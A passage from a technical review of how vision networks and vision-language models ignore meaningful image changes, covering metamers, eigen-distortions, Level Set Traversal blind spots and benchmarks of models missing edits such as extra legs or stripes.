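Tausani and colleagues then showed the images to 25 people. The researchers had stretched reference photographs from 12 ImageNet categories at three depths in an ordinary ResNet-50 and in one trained to resist ℓ2-limited attacks. Each image appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose among the 12 categories.

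People recognised images from the robust network more often than those from the ordinary one at every depth, which agrees with the metamer results. But this advantage shrank with depth. The robust network's images became harder to recognise as the stretched layer got deeper, while the ordinary network's images were easier to recognise from the deep layer than from the middle layer or the pixels.

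The stretched images show that the robust network's tolerance for deeper changes, such as changes of viewpoint, matches human recognition less well than a simpler test would suggest. In that test, Tausani and colleagues computed the images that excite each class output most strongly, and people recognised the robust network's images about as well as real photographs.

The ordinary network's trend does not necessarily contradict the metamer results, where recognition fell with depth, because "depth" means something different in each method. A metamer matches the photograph's response at the chosen layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze makes the images' responses differ there and holds the output fixed.

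Part of the ordinary network's trend may also have a simpler cause, which is that its pixel-level searches often fell short of their target for the class output. In the runs on 77 classes, 87% of them used all 500 rounds without meeting the target, compared with 6% of its deep-layer searches. These unfinished pixel-level searches reached on average 77% of the output that the best natural image produced, compared with 96% for the deep layer. Images that keep less of the class output may be harder to recognise for that reason alone. But unfinished searches can't explain the robust network's trend. Its pixel-level searches also fell short more often than its deep-layer searches (63% against 22%), but its pixel-level images were the easiest to recognise.

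The finding may not apply to every kind of adversarial training. Tausani and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞-limited attacks, using other networks instead of people to classify the images. As the stretched layer got deeper, networks with the same kind of training recognised the ResNet-50's images about equally well or better. But these networks may also share peculiarities that come from that training, so human judgements are needed here too.

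In tests on two vision transformers, other networks again served as judges. Images stretched in pixel space were hard to recognise, while those from the middle and deep layers were easier to recognise and similar to each other. The method thus gives distinct results for newer designs, but it is unknown whether people would agree with these judges.

### Measuring the smallest response near one image

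Metamers and stretched images can differ greatly from the original photograph. A local measure instead finds the small change to a given photograph that affects the network least, and compares that change with what people can see.

The two-pixel model with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ has an obvious answer. The score changes fastest along (3, 4) and not at all along (4, −3). A network layer has many outputs, each with its own gradient, and the Fisher information matrix combines them. For a network f with equal amounts of random noise added to each response, the matrix is

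J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x),

where ∂f/∂x lists how fast each response changes with each pixel value. A small change of length α in direction u moves the responses by a distance of about α√(uᵀJu). In the two-pixel model, J has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its eigenvectors, the directions that J only lengthens or shortens, are (3, 4), with an eigenvalue of 25, and (4, −3), with an eigenvalue of 0. A step of length 0.1 along (3, 4) changes the score by 0.1 × √25 = 0.5.

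In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) compute the directions with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which they call eigen-distortions. For a photograph with 150,528 values, J would have more than 22 billion entries, too many to store in practice. So they start from random noise and repeatedly multiply it by J and rescale it, without writing J out. The noise converges to the direction with the largest eigenvalue. They then subtract that eigenvalue from J's diagonal and repeat the process to find the direction with the smallest.

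If a model matches human vision, people should need much more of the distortion it predicts to be least noticeable than of the one it predicts to be most noticeable before they can detect each. Berardino and colleagues measured detection thresholds for both by showing participants an original photograph and a distorted copy for a second each and asking which was more distorted. The threshold was the amount of distortion at which participants chose correctly 75% of the time. The larger the ratio of the least-noticeable distortion's threshold to the most-noticeable one's, the better the model predicts what people see.

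Ten people did this for six photographs and six layers of VGG16, an object recognition network. Two of the early layers predicted human thresholds better than the deep layers did. With depth, the distortions that a layer responded to most became easier for people to see, but so, in general, did the ones it responded to least. So deep layers barely respond to some patterns that people see easily. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to ignore too much, or that its design forces it to discard information. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels.

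A generic four-layer network and a model built to imitate early stages of human vision were both trained to predict how distorted people judge an image to be. On new images from the same collection, the generic network's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, compared with 0.82 for the vision-based model. In the eigen-distortion test, with 19 participants, the vision-based model did much better. As in the task with two spheres, good scores on ordinary test images did not reveal large differences in what the models ignored.

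However, a visible distortion needn't change the true label. A dog behind a faint pattern is still a dog, so an object classifier should ignore the pattern. If VGG16 barely responds to a distortion that people can see, it differs from human perception but isn't necessarily making a recognition error. Eigen-distortions are better evidence of under-sensitivity in models meant to judge image quality, where any visible change matters.

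### Choosing distortions that separate several models

If two models have similar eigen-distortions, testing those distortions won't show which model is closer to human vision, even if the models differ in other directions. For this case, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, choose a pair of distortions on which a whole set of models disagrees as much as possible. If d(u) is a model's sensitivity to distortion u, they look for the pair u and v that maximises the variance across models of

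log [d(u) / d(v)].

They use a ratio because one model may simply respond more strongly than another to everything, which wouldn't be an interesting difference.

Researchers compared four versions of a model of early human vision, from a simple filter to the full design. For each version, they scaled two image distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matches human vision, a person should then find both equally visible. For one intermediate version, the first distortion was obvious and the second invisible, so the model was too insensitive to the first compared with the second. Another version had the opposite fault. For the full model and the simplest one, both distortions were visible.

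The researchers made these judgements by eye and did not measure thresholds. The good result for the simplest version is hard to reconcile with the human experiment by Berardino and colleagues, where it predicted thresholds worst of the four. A pair of distortions tests a model's sensitivity in only two directions, so a model can do well on that pair and still be wrong about other directions. The same method also distinguishes deep networks with different designs or types of training, but deciding which network is closer to people would again require human thresholds.

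### What the results depend on

All of these methods can show that a network treats very different images alike. The researchers' choices partly determine how different the images look.

| Method | What stays fixed | Starting point | Preference for natural-looking images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange in an invertible network | All class scores, exactly | Two real images, no search | None added |
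| Matching the scores of an ordinary network | All class scores, approximately | A real image | None |
| Metamers | One layer's response, approximately | Noise | None in the main tests |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | One class's output, approximately | Random codes | Strong, through the image generator |

If a search starts from noise and nothing steers it towards natural images, it may stop at the first noisy image that produces the right response, even if recognisable ones exist. Feather and colleagues varied the starting noise and the search settings, and recognition stayed poor, but they can't guarantee that the search samples a network's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks if the search finds unusual metamers more easily in some than in others.

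A preference for natural images has the opposite drawback, because it may miss noisy images that the network would accept and so make the network look more human than it is. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze learned from natural images, and its results for the ordinary ResNet-50 lacked the fine, noisy patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks. The generator is less likely to explain the difference between the robust and ordinary networks, since it produced the images for both. Another method, *MAME*, brings people into the search by using their feedback to explore metamers.

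How closely a metamer resembles the original photograph also depends on which layer it matches. A metamer of an early layer has to match many detailed responses, so it usually looks like the photograph even if later layers discard nearly everything. A metamer of the last layer has far fewer responses to match. A single recognition rate for the whole network would hide this difference, so results from different studies are comparable only if they use similar layers.

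None of these searches measures how often under-sensitivity occurs in use. They also don't limit the size of the change, although Jacobsen and colleagues later looked for under-sensitivity within a norm bound. A camera is very unlikely to record a noise-like metamer by accident, and networks that agree on ordinary photographs can behave very differently on images unlike any in their training data. An attacker who can submit any image could still use a metamer. The digits with planted cues are closer to an everyday failure, because a cue that was reliable during training can disappear without any attacker. However, real photographs don't carry their label in a single pixel.

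## How does Level Set Traversal find and measure blind spots?

Someone who computes a metamer or a stretched image fixes the network's response but can't choose what the result will look like. Level Set Traversal, which Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the user choose a target image. The algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and changes it step by step towards the target, such as a Scottish terrier, without letting the network's confidence in "goose" fall far. If it succeeds, it ends at a blind spot, an image that looks like the terrier but that the network still labels "goose" with high confidence.

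In their slides on the algorithm, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues report that ResNet-50's starting confidence in "goose" is 0.997 for the goose photograph and 0 for the terrier photograph, so the network doesn't already tend to confuse the two. The researchers also tried every pairing of five photographs (the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver) and found a blind spot for each pairing.

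### One step of the search

A small step that keeps the confidence in the source class, p, constant must be at right angles to the gradient of p, because p does not change along a level set. The algorithm uses the gradient of the loss, −log p, which lies along the same line because ∇(−log p) = −∇p / p.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a level set on which the gradient is never zero is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of values in the image. The search could therefore leave any point in a huge number of directions, and the target determines which one it takes. Each step goes as follows:

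1. Subtract the current image x from the target image to get the remaining difference, Δ.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss for the source class at x.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − ((g · Δ) / ‖g‖²) g.
4. Multiply the result by a scale factor η, normally 0.01, and add it to x.
5. Add a small correction in the direction that lowers the loss, limited to 0.002 per pixel value.
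6. Check the confidence. If it is more than 0.2 below the source image's confidence, discard the step and return the previous image. Otherwise, continue for up to 400 steps.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient g is (3, 4), and the remaining difference from the target, Δ, is (10, 0) in grey levels. The inner product g · Δ is 30 and ‖g‖² is 25, so the part of Δ along the gradient is 1.2 × (3, 4) = (3.6, 4.8). Removing it leaves (6.4, −4.8), which is at right angles to the gradient because 3 × 6.4 − 4 × 4.8 = 0. Scaling by 0.01 gives a step of (0.064, −0.048). The second pixel already matched the target, but the step moves it away to cancel the first pixel's effect on the loss.

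If the gradient stayed at (3, 4), the search would stall after moving (6.4, −4.8) in total, still 6 grey levels from the target. In a photograph with 150,528 values, losing one direction matters far less. A randomly chosen direction typically accounts for only about 1/388 of the length of a difference between two images (388 is the square root of 150,528). Real gradients aren't random, and they change along the way, but this rough estimate suggests why a blind spot can come so close to its target.

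The correction in the fifth step is necessary because level sets are curved, so even a step at right angles to the gradient drifts off them. The algorithm limits each correction to 0.002, about half a grey level, and smooths the corrections from one step to the next. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the correction in a test on 500 images, the final images were much further from their targets, probably because the model's confidence fell too far in many searches and they stopped early. A correction limit one-tenth the usual size was enough to prevent this.

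The algorithm's name is slightly inaccurate because the images lie in a superlevel set rather than on a single level set. The confidence may fall by up to 0.2, and the corrections can raise it above its starting value.

### Why the search takes hundreds of steps

With η = 0.01, each step removes about 1% of the remaining difference. After k steps, about 0.99ᵏ of the original difference is left, which is 90% after 10 steps and 1.8% after 400.

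We can check this against the same 500-image test, which used a normally trained ResNet-50 and several step counts. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the distance to the target by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The prediction below starts from the distance measured at 100 steps and reduces it by 1% with each further step.

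| Steps | Share of the difference left | Predicted RMSE | Measured RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | n/a | 0.141 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The close match means the search is nearly a plain cross-fade from the source to the target. The removed gradient components and the corrections are so small that they are noticeable only in the last row, where almost nothing of the source is left.

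Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the search typically needs 200 to 400 steps, and that after 10 steps the image is still visibly different from the target. They therefore consider it difficult to train networks on blind spots the way adversarial training uses standard attacks. On one graphics card, 400 steps took 102 seconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 25 seconds for a 100-step projected gradient descent attack, so a single step takes about the same time in both methods.

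The paper's tests suggest that a larger step could save much of this time. With η = 0.04, the search came equally close to the target in 100 steps (an average RMSE of 0.008), and confidence along the straight path back to the source was slightly higher than with the usual settings. But the distances varied more between images, so a few searches may have ended well short of their targets. Getting equally close in 10 steps would take an η of about 0.33, and a right-angle step that long could easily leave the level set.

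### How close the blind spots come

The main ImageNet experiment used about 1,000 source images, with five random targets from other classes for each. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in a normal version and a robust version trained against changes of up to 4/255. Besides RMSE, they used three measures of distance between a blind spot and its target:

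- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. It is 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a trained network, in this case AlexNet, responds to the two images. Despite its name, it is a distance, so it is 0 for identical images.

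| Network | RMSE | ℓ∞ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

For the normal ResNet-50, the typical difference from the target is about two grey levels, and the largest is about 12. The robust networks' blind spots are further away by every measure, but their ℓ∞ distances overstate the gap. A rough calculation from the average RMSE (0.029) and the average largest difference (0.746) shows that at most about 230 of the 150,528 values could differ by as much as 0.746.

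Balasubramanian and colleagues relied on the four measures and their own inspection, without asking other people to label the images. They describe the blind spots as clearly belonging to the target class to a human viewer. For the normal ResNet-50 this is hardly in doubt, because a picture of a terrier still looks like a terrier after its pixel values change by a couple of grey levels.

It is less certain for the robust DeiT-S, whose blind spots contain visible traces of the source image. Their LPIPS distance was 0.219. In the 500-image test, the normal ResNet-50's average LPIPS distance was 0.064 when 13% of the difference from the source remained, and 0.288 when 37% remained. The robust DeiT-S falls between the two, so some of its blind spots may look like double exposures. Balasubramanian and colleagues judge them to be much closer to the target than to the source, which is plausible,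 but a panel of judges like the one Tramèr and colleagues used would show how many people agree.

On CIFAR-10, the algorithm found blind spots in one normal and three robust WideResNets, which are wider versions of ResNet. The average RMSE was 0.020 for the normal network and between 0.109 and 0.127 for the robust ones, so the robust networks' blind spots were again further from their targets.

### Straight paths and the star-like structure

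Each search checks the network's confidence only along the slightly crooked route it follows. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the straight line from the source image to the blind spot stays in the source class, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence usually stayed high there too. For standard attacks, by contrast, they found that confidence collapses on the way to a real image of the class.

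They summarised the confidence in the source class with three measures:

- Path confidence is the average along the linear paths from a source image to its blind spots.
- Triangle confidence is the average over a triangle with the source image at one corner and two of its blind spots at the others. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of these three images. Five blind spots give ten triangles, and the researchers tested 66 evenly spaced points in each.
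- Triangle fraction is the share of the triangle where confidence is no more than a tolerance t below that of the source image.

| Network | Source image confidence | Path confidence | Triangle confidence | Triangle fraction, t = 0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
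| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

A set is star-like if it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point in the set stays inside the set. A starfish shape is star-like because its centre is such a point, but a ring has no such point. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set, so a disc is convex but a starfish shape isn't.

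Balasubramanian and colleagues claim that the superlevel set contains a star-like substructure, which is a weaker claim than that the whole set is star-like. The source image is the centre, and the linear path from it to each blind spot is a limb. They think there could be as many limbs as there are images in all the other classes. They are extrapolating from five targets per source image, but they chose the targets at random, and the high confidences along the paths show no sign that only a few targets work.

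They also report that the limbs end abruptly. If we continue the straight line even slightly beyond the blind spot, confidence in the source class falls quickly. This makes sense for the normal ResNet-50, because the line leads to an ordinary photograph of the target, which the network usually labels correctly.

The complete superlevel set probably isn't star-like around a typical photograph. When Vrabel and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, confidence often dropped considerably between two real photographs of the same class. So confidence can stay high along the straight line from a real photograph of a goose to an altered photograph of a terrier, but drop along the line to another real photograph of a goose.

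The regions where the network predicts a given class aren't convex either. Swaminathan and Akgün took four photographs with the same predicted class and checked the network's predictions across the simplest sheet of weighted averages between them. ResNet-50 predicted that class across the whole sheet for only 15.9% of the 1,000 classes. A convex region would contain the whole sheet, so at least 84% of these regions are not convex.

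The triangle measurements lead to a similar description of the limbs. The normal ResNet-50's confidence is 0.96 on the paths but only 0.56 across the triangles, so there are large areas of low confidence between two limbs. On CIFAR-10, the normal network's confidence across the triangles is 0.86, which suggests much smaller gaps between its limbs.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a good classifier would score. A goose image with a little terrier blended in still mainly shows a goose, so high confidence near the source is correct. If a classifier named whichever image had more than half the weight, its path confidence would be about 0.5. In an evenly spaced grid of 66 points, the source image has more than half the weight at 15, or 23%. The normal ResNet-50's scores of 0.96 and 0.56 are both well above these rough reference values, and the excess matters more than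 the raw scores.

A triangle is also a tiny sample of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest testing shapes with more corners if the number of sample points stays manageable. Mixing a source image with all five of its blind spots at the same spacing would take 3,003 points, less than five times the 660 they tested per source image. With ten blind spots, it would take 184,756.

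### Why the linear path might stay confident

Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a partial explanation for networks built from rectified linear units. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one, so the gradient of each raw score (an output before conversion to confidences) is constant there. Moving an image at right angles to that gradient leaves the score unchanged as long as the image stays in the region.

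Suppose a linear path crosses n regions. Each region's gradient rules out one direction, so there are typically d − n independent directions at right angles to all n gradients. If d is 150,528 and the path crosses 10,000 regions, that leaves 140,528 directions. Moving along any of them doesn't change the output in those regions.

This shows that long insensitive directions can exist, but not that one of them leads to a terrier. The argument also no longer guarantees such directions if the path crosses more regions than the image has values. And it can't be the whole explanation, because DeiT-S also has blind spots, and its activation function is smoother than a rectified linear unit.

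Smoothing the corrections may matter more. Balasubramanian and colleagues credit it with removing abrupt changes between steps, and say the final images are therefore "often" linearly connected to the source. Larger corrections also improved the linear path in the 500-image test. Average path confidence rose from 0.92 with a limit of 0.0002 per pixel value to 0.96 with the usual 0.002 and 0.98 with 0.02.

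### Is a blind spot just an adversarial example of its target?

The normal ResNet-50's blind spots are within about 12/255 of their targets on average. Such a blind spot looks almost identical to the terrier photograph, but the network classifies it as a goose. It is therefore also a small-perturbation adversarial example, although the change is somewhat larger than the usual bound of 8/255.

Part of that change is a faint remnant of the goose. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used 400 steps with η = 0.05, practically no remnant was left, and the average RMSE fell to 0.004, or about one grey level. The average ℓ∞ distance was still 0.04, about 10/255. So a faint pattern on the terrier photograph is enough to produce the network's response, even without a remnant of the goose that people might overlook.

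Let r be the small difference between the blind spot and the target. Each image on Level Set Traversal's linear path is a double exposure of two photographs plus a weakened copy of r. The mixtures between an altered revolver and a real golf ball have the same structure, with a different small pattern in place of r. Confidence collapses between the revolver and the golf ball but stays high on Level Set Traversal's path. A standard attack fits its pattern to one image, whereas Level Set Traversal builds r from gradients at hundreds of mixtures between the source and the target. A fairer comparison would also hold both patterns to the same size limit, because Level Set Traversal has no limit on the total change.

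The linear path therefore shows that the network can keep predicting "goose" across a range of images, including many that are close to neither the goose nor the terrier. A standard attack on the terrier produces only the last of these images. If the network still predicts "goose" for an image that people would call a terrier, it is by definition under-sensitive to the change from the goose to that image.

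But over-sensitivity may make this possible in a normal network, since every image on the path except the source contains some of the pattern r. A useful control would measure confidence in "goose" along a cross-fade between the two unaltered photographs. If confidence stayed high until the picture was mostly terrier, the network would be insensitive to the terrier even without r. If it fell early, the high confidence along the Level Set Traversal path would depend mainly on the pattern.

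The robust networks provide better evidence of under-sensitivity because small patterns affect them less. Their training allowed changes of up to 4/255, which can produce an RMSE of at most 0.016. Their blind spots average nearly twice that for the ResNet-50 (0.029) and about three times that for the DeiT-S. These blind spots lie outside the bound used in training, but most still resemble their targets.

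Robustness also limits how close a blind spot can be. If a network correctly labels every image within 12/255 of a terrier photograph, no "goose" blind spot can exist within that distance. The limb has to stop further from the terrier, although it may be wider along the way.

### Are the robust networks more under-sensitive?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude in their slides that adversarially trained models are "significantly more under-sensitive". In their paper, they base this mainly on the triangles and are more cautious about DeiT-S. The evidence supports the conclusion well for ResNet-50 but not for DeiT-S.

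Triangle fraction is misleading for comparing the networks because it measures each one against its own source confidence, which is lower for the robust networks. With a tolerance of 0.3, a point needs a confidence of about 0.69 to count for the normal ResNet-50, about 0.58 for the robust ResNet-50, and 0.46 for the robust DeiT-S. We can partly correct for this by choosing different tolerances that set similar thresholds.

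| Network and approximate threshold | Triangle fraction, normal | Triangle fraction, robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 0.68–0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S, 0.65–0.66 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| DeiT-S, 0.55–0.56 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

These thresholds are averages, since source confidence varies from image to image. The correction barely affects the result for ResNet-50, but for DeiT-S it reverses the robust network's apparent advantage at a tolerance of 0.3. Balasubramanian and colleagues take the robust network's higher fraction (0.76 against 0.73) as a sign that its superlevel sets are large at lower confidences. The sets may well be large, but they aren't larger than the normal network's at the same confidence.

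Triangle confidence has no such threshold, but it partly repeats path confidence. If the 66 evenly spaced points form a triangular grid with 11 on each side, 21 of them lie on the two linear paths from the source to the blind spots. With triangle confidence M and path confidence P, the average over the other 45 points is approximately

(66M − 21P) / 45.

| Network | All 66 points | The 45 points off the two paths |
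|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Leaving out the paths widens the gap between the two ResNet-50 networks and narrows the one between the two DeiT-S networks. It also shows how thin the normal ResNet-50's limbs are.

The blind spot's distance from the target also affects the comparison. A search that stops early leaves more of the source in the blind spot, so confidence in the source class is higher throughout the triangle. In the 500-image test, the normal ResNet-50's triangle confidence fell from 0.91 after 100 steps to 0.56 after 400. With a scale factor of 0.001, it was almost 1.0, but the images had hardly moved from the source. The robust networks' blind spots are further from their targets, which could by itself give them higher scores.

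This can't explain the whole difference for ResNet-50. After 200 steps, the normal network's images had an LPIPS distance of 0.064 from their targets, slightly further than the robust network's finished blind spots at 0.057. The normal network's triangle confidence was then 0.70, well below the robust network's 0.83. The samples weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between these two networks.

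The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. With a tolerance of 0.1, the triangle fraction was 0.81 for the normal network and above 0.99 for all three robust ones. Triangle confidence differed much less, at 0.86 for the normal network and 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79 for the robust ones. The robust networks' fractions were so high in large part because their source confidences were only 0.63 to 0.75.

For all three robust networks, triangle confidence was more than 0.1 above source confidence. On average, the networks were more certain of a label such as "airplane" for mixtures of an airplane and two blind spots than for the airplane itself. The corrections probably contribute because they always push confidence up, even when it hasn't fallen. Triangle confidence therefore depends on how easily the search can raise confidence as well as how much the network ignores.

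### Where the algorithm works and who has used it

Level Set Traversal needs accurate gradients from the network. Some networks have parts that aren't differentiable or that behave randomly, which makes the gradients useless or unreliable. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest two methods from research on attacks. One replaces the non-differentiable part with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and the other averages the gradients over many random runs. Both often require many more steps.

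An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a network has no blind spots. If the gradient is wrong, the algorithm removes the wrong part of the step, and the network's confidence may fall even though another route would have kept it high. The same problem affects standard attacks, which can fail because a defence has hidden the gradients rather than removed the weakness.

Stretch-and-Squeeze doesn't have this problem, because it uses no gradients. Tausani and colleagues also ran it in the opposite direction, looking for images that almost completely suppressed a class output while staying comparatively close to a starting image that strongly excited that output, so it can search for both under-sensitivity and over-sensitivity. But it doesn't aim at a particular target photograph, so it can't replace Level Set Traversal for finding an image of a terrier that a network labels "goose".

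Balasubramanian and colleagues think blind spots will be difficult to eliminate. Training the network on more goose and terrier pairs wouldn't be enough, because the limbs of "goose" reach towards arbitrary images of every other class, and there are far too many pairs to treat separately. Their view is a hypothesis, as they didn't try to train a network without blind spots. A general change to training might shorten many limbs at once, and the greater distances for the robust networks suggest that this is possible, at least near the targets.

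Later work has discussed the blind spots more than it has tested them. Vrabel and colleagues call them pathological samples that are, from the model's perspective, outside the distribution of normal images. This reasonably describes the faint pattern, which no camera would produce, but the pictures can be within a few grey levels of ordinary photographs. *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (Sadasivan, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the algorithm's developers, includes the 2023 work in a chapter. The thesis's abstract describes the network's output as staying the same despite "significant noise". This is a loose summary because the search adds a carefully directed change, not random noise.

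Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on newer vision models. The published figures cover two network designs on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the robust version is more under-sensitive for one design but not the other.

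## Can under-sensitivity be measured with natural or edited images?

Metamers and blind spots show that a network can be under-sensitive, but not how often this causes errors in practice. To find out, researchers can collect ordinary changes, such as an extra stripe in a logo or a dog facing the other way, and count how many the model misses.

### The missed-edit rate

The simplest measure uses pairs of images, each made up of an original and an edited version with a different correct answer. We keep only the pairs whose original the model answers correctly, then compute

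missed-edit rate = (kept pairs in which the answer stays the same) / (kept pairs).

Suppose a model sees 100 pairs and classifies 80 of the originals correctly. In 28 of those 80 pairs, it gives the same answer after the edit, so its missed-edit rate is 28/80, or 35%. The other 20 pairs don't count, because an unchanged answer means little if the first answer was wrong. For example, if a model calls a dog a cat and someone then replaces the dog with a cat, repeating "cat" is correct. With only 80 pairs, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 45%.

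Suppose the model gives the correct new answer in 40 of the remaining 52 pairs and a new wrong answer in 12. Its accuracy on the 80 edited images is 50%. Accuracy alone would overstate the model's under-sensitivity, because the answer did change in 12 of the 40 errors.

A model that changed its answers at random would have a very low missed-edit rate. A fair test therefore also includes harmless edits of a similar size and reports how often the answer changes when it shouldn't.

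Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the model is asked to do. A puma with a fifth leg is still a puma, so a classifier that names animals should ignore the extra leg, but a system that counts legs should count five.

### Familiar objects with one thing changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. They showed the models altered versions of well-known objects and asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. The test has 1,392 images, including copies at different sizes. They made the animals and logos with image generators and the rest with code, and people rejected any generated image that was poor or debatable.

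The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Example of a change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird | 2.1% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star too few | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing from the starting position | 26.3% |
| Game boards | An extra row | 2.3% |
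| Optical illusions | Two circles that normally match now differ in size | 23.7% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

These figures average about 13%. Vo and colleagues report 17.05% because they also count the illusions in their original form, on which the models did much better.

On average, 75.7% of the answers were the familiar ones, such as two legs for a bird. This is close to a missed-edit rate, because all five models passed a check on 66 unaltered images. But the check didn't include an original for every altered image, and the patterned grids have no familiar original. For the illusions, the check tested whether models could name the illusion and recall the usual question and answer. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the unaltered illusions themselves, it was right only 43% of the time.

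A yes-or-no version of the test comes closer to the definition of under-sensitivity. For example, a model asked whether an animal has four legs should answer "yes" for the original image and "no" for the altered one. All five models were right about the originals, but their accuracy on the altered images averaged 25.1%. Since the only possible wrong answer is an unchanged "yes", they missed about 75% of the edits.

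The extra legs are easy to see. People could count them almost perfectly after two seconds, and Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, was right 74% of the time. The correct answer may be less obvious elsewhere in the test, since people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%. If people can't agree on the answer in the time allowed, a model's failure is weaker evidence of under-sensitivity.

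Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Grok-4. GPT-5's accuracy was 30.7% by their method of averaging, with 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on legs. Grok-4's accuracy was 17.7%, close to that of the five earlier models, but only 54% of its answers were familiar ones, so it missed fewer edits without answering many more questions correctly.

A prompt can have the same effect. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of normal and altered animals and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The model then gave the familiar answer 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. The hint rules out the familiar answer before the model has processed the image, so the lower missed-edit rate is poor evidence of better vision. Giving the same hint with unaltered animals would show how much the hint alone changes the answers.

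### Does the fault lie in the encoder or in how the model reads it?

A vision-language model has an encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The language model has also learned from text that birds have two legs. If it answers "two" regardless of the image, the whole system looks visually insensitive even if its encoder registered the third leg.

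Several results suggest that the models rely on knowledge from text. Removing the background, which helps identify the subject, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models to answer only from the image raised accuracy by less than two points. But knowledge from text can't explain why 43% of answers about the patterned grids matched what the surrounding cells would suggest, because the researchers invented those grids.

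An earlier study blamed the encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching images with their captions and that many open vision-language models use. They searched two large collections for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost alike but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, encodes differently. They measured this by cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers u and v is

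(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A "CLIP-blind" pair had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

A test made from 150 of these pairs has simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both images, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that, although GPT-4V was still more than 50 points below people. The other models scored below 25%.

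A score below chance suggests under-sensitivity rather than confusion. Random errors wouldn't produce such a score, but giving the same answer to both images would, because one of the two answers must then be wrong. The result doesn't show how common under-sensitivity is, because the researchers chose pairs that CLIP was likely to confuse. It also dates from around November 2023, when they accessed GPT-4V.

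Tong and colleagues give two further reasons for blaming the encoder. Models built on CLIP largely failed on the same kinds of visual detail that CLIP handled badly, with correlations above 0.7 for two of these models. Adding DINOv2's output to CLIP's also improved answers about visual details. Mixing the two outputs made the model worse at following instructions, but alternating between them avoided this.

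However, CLIP can still preserve the difference between two images whose similarity is 0.95. If their lists of numbers are vectors of length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart. A later part of the system could learn to use that gap to distinguish the images.

Vo and colleagues tested this idea on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model with a different encoder, SigLIP. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones.

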